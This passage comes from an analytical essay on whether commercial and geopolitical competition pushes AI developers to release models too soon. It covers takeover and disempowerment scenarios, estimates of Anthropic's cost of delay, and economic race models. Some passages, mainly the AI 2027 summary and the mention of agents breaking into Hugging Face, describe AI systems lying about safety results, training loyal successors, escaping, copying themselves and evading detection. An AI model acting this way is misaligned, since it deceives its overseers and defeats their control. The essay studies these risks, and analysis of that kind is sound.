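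Two possibilities complicate the case for patience. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to pay for stronger precautions. If progress is very fast, Christiano expects the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory before much public deployment. Customer demand would then matter much less.

### Harm when every system does its job

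In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes a catastrophe driven mainly by competition. In his main story, software companies sell an assistant that can run a business. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with one another in materials, construction and machinery, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

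The firms supply people with cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have harmed anyone. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. By the time people agree that the firms are not serving their long-term interests, they depend on the firms to survive, and governments can't shut the firms down without a civil war. The firms eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

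Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In a much faster version, autonomous trading programs have deals with almost every major company by day 150. The ending stays the same because competitors trying to produce more replace any firm or institution that slows down. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away.

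Slowing down one AI company would therefore achieve little. But the story does less to show that well-behaved systems can cause disaster, because the firms' true objectives emerged from training, are opaque, and only roughly amount to maximising production. If each firm really served its shareholders, it is unclear why they would let it use up their drinking water. The best reply is that each firm's shareholders get the profit from its production, while everyone shares the damage.

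An invented example shows how this can happen when every system does what its owner wants. Suppose 100 firms each pay their staff $12 million a year, and the staff spend it all on the firms' products, divided evenly among the firms. AI could do the same work at each firm for $2 million a year, which would go to a data-centre operator that buys nothing from the firms. Suppose also that each dollar of lost sales reduces a firm's profit by a dollar.

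A firm that automates alone saves $10 million and loses only $120,000 in sales. If all 100 firms automate, each saves $10 million but loses $12 million in sales, and their staff lose their wages. A firm that kept its staff while the other 99 automated would do even worse, losing $11.88 million in sales and saving nothing. The firms and their staff all end up worse off even though every AI system worked perfectly. If the developer had spent another year testing, the firms would have faced the same choice a year later.

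*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning from the economy to culture and the state. It argues that these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI systems become better than people at almost every job, workers will lose their wages and with them much of their influence as customers.

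A government could tax what the firms save and give the money to their former staff. In the invented example, this would replace $10 million of the $12 million in wages lost at each firm, and the firms would recover most of their lost sales. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They point to countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments need little from taxpayers and can listen to them less. An automated police force would also have no human officers who might refuse an order. The comparison with oil has some force, but Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

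The early stages might look like success. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI automates some tasks, then collapse before it has automated them all. People might also stay rich while losing their say over what the economy produces. In the worse case, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. This last step seems less convincing than the steps towards a loss of influence, because it also requires property rights and voting to stop protecting people.

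According to the paper, the drift can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". No safety test on an individual model would detect this, so a careful developer could pass every test honestly and still add to the problem. The paper describes pressure on companies to adopt AI and on countries to keep up with one another, much more than pressure on developers to launch by a certain date.

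Delay could give governments time to measure the loss of human influence and strengthen democratic institutions. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the stronger the incentive to evade it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise holds that much of the work of managing this risk comes after deployment, as society integrates AI and ensures that people can meet their needs.

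Gradual accounts of AI catastrophe do need AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these accounts, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed large numbers of people, much of the process that leads to catastrophe would stop too.

### A race between two countries

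Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with three others. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain wants to win "twin arms races" against China and against other American companies, so it builds models that are especially good at AI research. Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50%.

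In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses Agent-1 internally before selling it. Ordinary commercial pressure leads OpenBrain to release the model, after several competitors' public models match or beat its previous one, Agent-0. But the dangerous work happens inside the company, where the next model, Agent-2, triples the speed of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection.

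Later in the story, the company's AI systems lie about the results of safety research and train their successors to be loyal to them. Researchers find out, and there is a public outcry. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) summarises the choice as one in which the evidence of misalignment is speculative and China is only months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the one written first, OpenBrain races on and humanity dies. The other, added later, starts from roughly the same premises, but a slowdown leads to a more hopeful outcome.

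Fear of China matters far more than profit at this point. The threat of lawsuits or lost customers would probably not change the decision, because the people making it think the alternative is a Chinese victory. OpenBrain can delay only as long as its lead lasts. With a six-month lead, it could spend five months on repairs and still be first, but with a two-month lead it would have to persuade its rival to wait too.

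The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing AI slowly. In the 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time. In his view, slower development could therefore prevent the catastrophe, but it would require an agreement between states.

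### When building the system is enough

The argument made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares hardly depends on early deployment. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and whatever its purpose. In their account, developers train these systems rather than designing their goals piece by piece, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. The first system able to overpower humanity would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

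On this view, careful testing before release comes too late if the system has already been built. Testing brings the system into contact with people and computers, and a mind that far beyond ours could escape through either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also being tested, but they were far too weak for the incident to support the rest of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the work internationally before anyone builds such a system.

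Commercial pressure can still help explain why companies try to build superintelligence, but only through claim (a), that capable systems are worth building. The argument would be almost unaffected if claims (b) and (c), about the cost of waiting to deploy, were both false.

The main dispute is whether experience with weaker systems would teach developers enough to make the stronger ones safe. In a discussion of *The problem*, a statement of the institute's position, one commenter thought takeover would be about a third as likely if there were three years of work on near-human systems before they became obviously superintelligent. This is one person's estimate, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to value patience during development. Yudkowsky and Soares would mostly reject that reason.

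| Account | Role of commercial pressure | What patience would change |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Gets a model deployed once it looks safe enough to sell | A lot, if developers used the time to find better tests and training methods |
| Christiano | Drives companies and governments to delegate more decisions | Little from one developer; more if the whole handover slowed |
| Critch | Causes the harm by replacing whoever automates too slowly | Little, unless competition itself eased |
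| Kulveit and colleagues | Pushes people out of work and, with state rivalry, out of power | Time to strengthen human influence, but no solution by itself |
| *AI 2027* | Speeds up research and release, but rivalry with China decides the outcome | Possibly everything, if both countries slowed down |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Helps explain why anyone builds the system | Almost nothing once the system exists |

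## How much does a developer lose by waiting?

A developer the size of Anthropic would lose something like $1.6 billion in sales by holding back a good new model for six weeks. This figure depends on a guess about how much a new model adds to sales, so the true loss could be a quarter as large or more than twice as large. But the loss is probably far below the $7.8 billion Anthropic takes in over six weeks, because the older models would stay on sale.

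Claim (b), that the developer loses money or position with each week of waiting, is therefore true. Claim (c), that this loss outweighs known danger, depends on how much the developer loses.

### Why a finished model loses value

A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude, its family of models. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

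A company can wait six weeks to launch a model and still earn such sums back. The money is already spent, so the delay adds only the cost of financing it for longer. The blogger thezvi puts the interest rate on Anthropic's riskier debt at about 8.5%. At that rate, six weeks' interest on the whole $5.9 billion is about $58 million, and any single model would account for only part of that.

A developer loses more when waiting cuts into its time in the lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. A six-week wait could therefore use up most of a model's time in first place. Epoch also estimates that models with downloadable weights trail the frontier by about four months, so customers may soon be able to get similar abilities from any company that runs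 one of these downloadable models.

Prices fall quickly too. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, a Claude model it released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Another new version, Fable 5.1, cut the cost of typical work by about 25%. A developer can therefore usually charge the most for a given ability when it is first offered.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would earn $100 million in its first week and $4 million less in each week after that, until it earned nothing after 25 weeks, for a total of $1.3 billion. If earnings fall because rivals make progress, a developer that launches six weeks late misses the six best weeks. It loses $540 million, which is more than 40% of the income, by missing about a quarter of the model's life. If earnings fall only because the developer's own next model replaces this one, and that model is also six weeks late, the developer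 still earns the full $1.3 billion, but six weeks later. The lead changes often among developers, which suggests that the first case is closer to the truth.

Developers also have to book computing capacity long before they know which model will run on it. Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it warns that its profit margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

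### What Anthropic's accounts show

The best public evidence on these costs is the prospectus, or Form S-1, that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. A company files this document with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and that the operating loss was $693 million. The $80.7 billion loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing, because about $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes and other agreements that investors can convert into shares.

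Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, or 55% of its revenue. It earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, but only $1.72 in the third, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026).

Anthropic reported its third-quarter results on 2 November. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. It blames the loss mainly on computing power it bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic also cites $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations.

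With results this close to break-even, one delayed launch could turn a quarterly profit into a loss. Managers who now report to shareholders every three months may worry about that more than the long-run cost of the delay justifies.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The table compares them with Anthropic's figures for 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

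| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | Yes, but leaked and not filed |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Yes, as US rules require for annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | US rules do not require it for part of a year |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | No |

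A Business Today headline from November 2026 puts OpenAI's more recent revenue at $10 billion and its losses at $10.9 billion. The headline doesn't give the period or mention an audit, so these figures can't be compared with the others. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both lost more than they took in. Anthropic has since come close to covering its costs, but the audited figures can't show whether OpenAI has too.

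About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned was about $10.8 billion, or only about eight weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. The company now offers discounts to businesses that sign for several years and agree to spend a minimum amount.

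About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in revenue in the year to September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). If several of them switched to a rival's new model, Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue within weeks.

The prospectus also gives some idea of how Anthropic sees the danger of falling behind. The company writes that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the computing power it has ordered. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

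Warnings like these are weak evidence about the size of the loss. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to include almost anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risks over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The first is that its models have behaved in harmful ways that nobody asked for, and may do so again.

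### The computing bill

In October, journalists who tried to add up Anthropic's computing commitments got totals ranging from about $450 billion to $807 billion because they counted different things.

The lowest total comes from the *Wall Street Journal*'s reading of a draft prospectus and covers cloud contracts, under which Anthropic rents time on other companies' machines. The contracts include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft and $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented through smaller firms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Anthropic also leases chips directly, including more than $160 billion worth of Google's chips through the manufacturer Broadcom. With these leases, the total is over $600 billion.

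MarketWatch's $807 billion figure also includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make. In September, Reuters had reported at least $518 billion, based on an earlier draft and covering only the next ten years. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that Anthropic would owe about 80% of that amount even if it used less capacity or tried to cancel.

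Anthropic has since published its own total, which was $900.9 billion on 10 November. It covers purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and about half is due by the end of 2030. It leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that do not fix an amount.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the amount Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion. This part of its obligations bears most directly on a launch decision. It comes to about $1.4 billion a week, slightly more than Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter, so the company needs to keep growing.

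But most of this bill is probably the same whether a particular model launches in March or in May. The commitments increase Anthropic's need for revenue but don't add much to the revenue it would lose through a delay. They would make waiting more expensive if the company were short of cash and had to borrow on bad terms.

### An estimate for six weeks

Anthropic told prospective investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, slightly less than the figure it later filed. Either figure gives about $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion over six weeks.

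If a new model would raise revenue by a fifth as soon as it went on sale, waiting six weeks forgoes a fifth of the $7.8 billion in revenue for that period, or $1.56 billion. The one-fifth increase is an assumption, and the table shows how the loss changes with the size of the increase and the length of the wait.

| Revenue the new model would add | 2 weeks' wait | 6 weeks' wait | 12 weeks' wait |
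|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.13 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.78 billion |
| 20% | $0.52 billion | $1.56 billion | $3.12 billion |
| 50% | $1.3 billion | $3.9 billion | $7.8 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. New customers, more computing power and more than one new model probably all contributed, so a 20% increase from a single model seems reasonable. A model that opened up a new market could add much more, since revenue grew by 144% in the quarter before. New models can also reduce what existing customers pay. Anthropic says price cuts introduced with new versions, together with contract discounts, reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

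Only part of the lost revenue would have been profit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year after paying for serving, sales partners and marketing. On that basis, the six-week wait would cost about $1 billion in profit.

The estimate would be too low if customers left during the wait and stayed away. Losing 2% of sales for a year would cost Anthropic another $1.4 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, nearly doubling the loss. This is possible because its customers can leave easily, but they can return just as easily when the better model arrives.

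Losing $1 billion would be worth it for a developer if that removed a 5% chance of a failure that would cost it $20 billion. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns damage of more than $1 trillion. If waiting reduced the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent about $1 billion in expected harm, though most of that harm would fall on other people. So a large cost of delay does not by itself establish claim (c).

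The same delay has become much more expensive in dollars as revenue has grown. At their average revenues for 2025, Anthropic would have lost only about $0.1 billion by waiting six weeks, and OpenAI about $0.3 billion. But the loss is 2.3% of a year's revenue in every case. A manager who looks at the dollar figure may feel far more pressure than one who looks at the percentage.

### Why the loss may be smaller

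Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can supply. When it has no spare chips, a better model can't bring in much more revenue unless it earns more per chip, either because customers will pay more for it or because it does more work with the same hardware. The shortage therefore reduces how much Anthropic loses by delaying a model that is capable but expensive to run. It reduces the loss much less for a model like Opus 5.5, whose lower prices came partly from greater efficiency. Researchers can also use the chips set aside for a delayed model.

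Slow adoption can also reduce what a developer loses by waiting, but only if it is very slow. Suppose business customers move to the new model evenly over a full year, and a successor replaces it on a fixed date after six months. The six-week wait then costs about $0.7 billion, less than half of the $1.56 billion above. If all the customers move within two months, gradual adoption saves the developer nothing, because the wait delays every customer's move by six weeks.

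Releasing a model also helps rivals catch up. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these are likely to include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers. Nobody can copy a model this way before it is on sale, so a developer that released earlier would have started to lose part of the lead it seems to lose by waiting.

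A developer can fall behind for a while and still grow quickly. The commentator thezvi thinks that Anthropic's models were worse in practice than OpenAI's and others' for part of the third quarter, and he blames this for its slower growth. Its revenue still rose by 47% in three months. Some people attribute the slowdown to the season instead, and nobody knows how much faster Anthropic would have grown with the best model, so falling behind may still have cost it revenue. Thezvi expected Opus 5.5 to bring faster growth by the end of the year.

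Anthropic's history also counts against the idea that the first company to reach a market keeps it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it earned only $41 million in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. In 2025 its revenue was about a third of OpenAI's. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned two and a half times as much as OpenAI had in all of 2025. But Anthropic may have succeeded partly because it was early with products for programmers, so its rise is better evidence that a leader can be overtaken than that delay is harmless.

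Anthropic can also afford to wait. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its stock-market listing in November and a private sale of shares to business partners raised about $105 billion more. The total is more than three times the $70.7 billion it has committed to pay in the year to September 2027. A smaller developer with the same bills might have to launch to stay in business.

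New shareholders could still press for faster launches, but they can't outvote the seven founders, who together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe before training and deploying them, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Such a promise is easier to make than to keep, but the founders have the votes to keep it. They and their staff also own many shares, so if the price fell during a long delay, the people making the decision would lose a lot of their own money.

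## When does competition lead companies to release too soon?

Competition is most likely to lead a company to release too soon when the first to launch gains a lasting advantage and would pay for only part of the damage if its system failed. In some economic models, though, a rival makes a company wait too long, because the company would rather let someone else find out whether the technology is safe. The basic trade-off is easiest to see with one company that has finished an AI system and must decide how long to test it.

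### How long would one company test?

Delaying release by t months for testing and repair lowers the chance of a disaster, p(t). The decision-maker loses L if a disaster happens and c for each month of delay. The best t minimizes the total expected loss, p(t)L + ct.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of disaster after t months of testing is p(t) = 10% × e^(−t/3), and each month of delay costs $2 billion. The chance of disaster is 10% without testing, 3.7% after three months and 1.4% after six. Each month removes about 28% of the remaining risk, so the early months lower the risk more than the later ones.

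Further testing lowers the risk at a rate of p(t)/3 per month, which lowers the expected loss at a rate of p(t)L/3 per month. Testing is worthwhile as long as this second rate is more than c. The decision-maker should stop when the two are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to 3c/L. This takes t = 3 × ln(0.1L/3c) months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If L is the $1 trillion that society as a whole would lose, testing should continue until the risk falls to 0.6%, which takes about 8.4 months. A company that would itself lose only $150 billion stops at 4%, after about 2.7 months. A company that would lose $50 billion would accept a risk of 12%, and since the risk starts at 10%, it does no testing.

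Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar product and would win customers during the delay. If this raises the cost of waiting to $4 billion a month, the company with $150 billion at stake cuts its testing from 2.7 months to about three weeks.

| Who decides | Loss from a disaster | Monthly cost of delay | Best wait | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $2 billion | 8.4 months | 0.6% |
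| Company without a rival | $150 billion | $2 billion | 2.7 months | 4% |
| Company with a rival | $150 billion | $4 billion | 0.7 months | 8% |
| Company with less to lose | $50 billion | $2 billion | None | 10% |

The company with a rival releases 7.8 months earlier than would be best for society. About 5.7 months of that gap arise because most of the harm would fall on other people, and only 2.1 are due to the rival. The rival's arrival doesn't shorten the wait that is best for society, because the sales one company loses go to the other.

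The evidence for Anthropic suggests a cost below $2 billion a month. The earlier estimate of $1 billion in lost profit over six weeks comes to about $0.7 billion a month, and at that cost a company with $150 billion at stake would test for nearly six months. Society's loss could also be far more than $1 trillion. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*), so $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths. A loss ten times as large would add about seven months to the best wait for society.

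The formula also assumes that testing reduces the risk. In Cotra's story about Magma, the model passes the same tests no matter how often the company runs them. Each month of testing would then cost $2 billion and leave the risk at 10%.

### A race for one prize

In the example, the rival only makes delay more expensive, but a real rival can also cut its own testing in response. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the results.

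In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

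When nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth more when e is large. But the cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to make its own AI safe.

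If μ and the enmity between teams, e, are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving e lowers the chance with five teams to 60%. If e is 0, every team chooses full safety.

These teams cut safety even though they would lose everything they care about in a disaster. In this model, then, making companies bear the losses from a disaster would not be enough to end the race. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) concludes that the race can stop only if companies bear those losses, and he derives the level of liability that would make waiting worthwhile again. The two results are compatible because liability may be necessary but not sufficient, especially if losing to a rival feels nearly as bad as a disaster.

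Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own skill, and 42% when each knows both. Without any information, a team has to choose one level of safety for all cases, but if it learns that its rival is close behind, it has a strong reason to take less care.

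Adding teams can even make the race safer when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only the less skilled teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model is too simple to estimate the risk of a real race, because there is one prize, each team chooses once, and giving up a certain amount of safety always brings the same advantage. But the model does show that competition alone can cause reckless behaviour when second place is worth little.

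### When is it worth launching first?

Most AI companies can still sell something if a rival launches first, so the size of the first company's advantage matters. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can launch now or test their products for one period and then decide whether to launch. A firm that launches now learns for certain whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. If the product is safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters. Choi and colleagues suggest that users' data would help the early firm improve its product, and that customers would find it hard to switch.

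Their formulas give a simple example if the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and a test always reveals which. Suppose there is a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns the market as a whole $100 million per period, and an unsafe one costs the firms $100 million before they withdraw it.

Launching in the first period has an expected loss of $10 million (45% × $100 million − 55% × $100 million). Both firms should therefore wait. If the products turn out to be safe, the firms share the market equally in the second period, so each expects to earn $22.5 million (45% × $50 million).

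But suppose that a firm launching alone would later keep 80% of the market. It would expect to lose $10 million in the first period and gain 45% × $80 million in the second, for a total of $26 million. Its rival would expect $9 million. If both launch, they share the early loss and each expects $17.5 million. Each firm then does better by launching, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. The table shows how the outcome depends on the early firm's advantage.

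| Market share kept by an early firm | Both wait | Both launch | One firm launches alone | The other firm waits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $22.5m each | $17.5m each | $17.0m | $18.0m | Both wait |
| 70% | $22.5m each | $17.5m each | $21.5m | $13.5m | Both wait or both launch |
| 80% | $22.5m each | $17.5m each | $26.0m | $9.0m | Both launch |

At 70%, each firm wants to do whatever the other does. When both firms launch in such a case, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by FOMO, or fear of missing out. A rumour that a competitor is about to launch could start one, while a believable promise to wait could prevent it.

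If the two companies use similar methods, their products are more likely to be both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues find that this similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so both companies expect to compete later, which makes a head start more valuable.

Delay also hurts customers, who go without the product, so Choi and colleagues don't recommend always making a company without rivals pay for all the damage it causes. If customers would gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company releases at the best time for society when it pays for a third of the damage. In the testing example, including customers' losses in the same proportion would raise society's cost of delay to $6 billion a month and shorten the best wait for society from 8.4 months to 5.1. That is still nearly twice as long as the company with $150 billion at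 stake would wait, even without a rival.

### Letting someone else go first

The firms in the table know that a test will settle the question. When tests are less reliable, launching may be the only way to be sure, and each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's launch.

Suppose tests catch 70% of unsafe products, the chance that both products are unsafe is 60%, and a firm that launches early keeps only 55% of the market. With the same profits and losses as before, each firm expects $10 million if both launch now and $4.7 million if both wait. If only one launches now, it expects $2 million and its rival expects $18 million. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither launches now, although both would earn more if both did.

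Choi and colleagues find that firms race when the technology has a moderate chance of being unsafe and going first is valuable enough. When the danger is greater, they tend to wait for each other, and when it is greater still, they have no reason to launch early even if they cooperate. Companies would therefore be most likely to release too soon when they think the danger is moderate.

When each firm waits for the other to launch first, both may lose out, but everyone else may benefit. If a failure would harm the public enough, and the present and future matter about equally, society does best when neither firm launches in the first period. For example, drug companies may well lose money by waiting to see a competitor's results, but patients might prefer that they wait.

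The model depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. That might be true of a faulty coding assistant, but it would not be true of an AI system that had copied itself to other computers or one whose weights anyone could download. Firms also can't rely on learning from a competitor's mistake if the mistake could kill the people who are supposed to learn from it.

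Choi and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) modeled the adoption of a risky technology across several sectors of the economy and found that society should adopt it gradually, speeding up as people learn about the risks. OpenAI's limited release of Astra follows a similar pattern, though a company that widens access because its rivals are doing so may not wait to learn much. Choi and colleagues also discuss the economist Joshua Gans (2025), who found that the case for delay depends on how people learn about the harms and whether they can reverse them.

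### More companies, more speed

A company can also save time by spending less on safety while it builds a model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

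When more than a certain number of firms compete to build AGI, they keep racing even though building it has become a bad bet for the winner. Wioletta Dziuda explains in a summary from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well race and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. A catastrophe would cost each of two firms $100 billion. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets $60 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if only one firm builds AGI and 40% if both race. A firm that builds AGI alone expects to gain 70% × $60 billion − 30% × $100 billion, or $12 billion, so it goes ahead.

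If a firm's rival is already building AGI, the firm expects to lose $30 billion by staying out. If it joins, it has an even chance of winning, so it expects to lose 40% × $100 billion − 60% × $30 billion, or $22 billion. It joins because that loss is smaller. Even a firm that knew it would win the race would expect to lose $4 billion, and both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

An executive in this position could honestly warn the public about AI while spending billions on it. They might also welcome regulation, because a rule that applied to every company would let theirs slow down without falling behind. But a company might have other reasons to ask for regulation, such as making it harder for new competitors to enter the market, so a call for rules doesn't prove that its leaders feel trapped in a race.

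In the model, giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few enough firms, extra money or computing power can make the result safer because they spend some of it on precautions. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with only a few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that mergers, or a cautious government project, could sometimes help.

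Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate how much of the haste is due to the race from how much is due to harm that falls on others. His model concerns the speed of research, not the date of release. It covers the period from when AI can automate software engineering for AI research to when it outperforms top human experts in every scientific field.

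Gan takes his main assumptions from the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040* plan was discussed earlier. Three companies working at full speed would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then sets the strength of competition so that companies in the model choose this speed. If they instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

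Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk. The contest's share is smaller if the other cause is removed first, and the average across the two orders is about 65%. This average falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%.

The rival had a much smaller effect in the testing example, where most of the shortfall came from ignoring harm to other people. Gan leaves the public's losses out of his calculation, so the only harm his companies ignore is harm to one another. Counting the public's losses would make competition a smaller part of the problem and could justify an even slower pace.

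Gan assumes the 18 months, so the figure is not evidence that companies will race. He shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such speed. In some versions of the model, such as those where the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, the companies would not choose the speed he assumes, however strong the contest.

The model suggests that safety spending can't fully make up for haste. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. The controls could reduce the danger, but each company would still gain just as much from going faster.

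### Five careful developers can still go wrong

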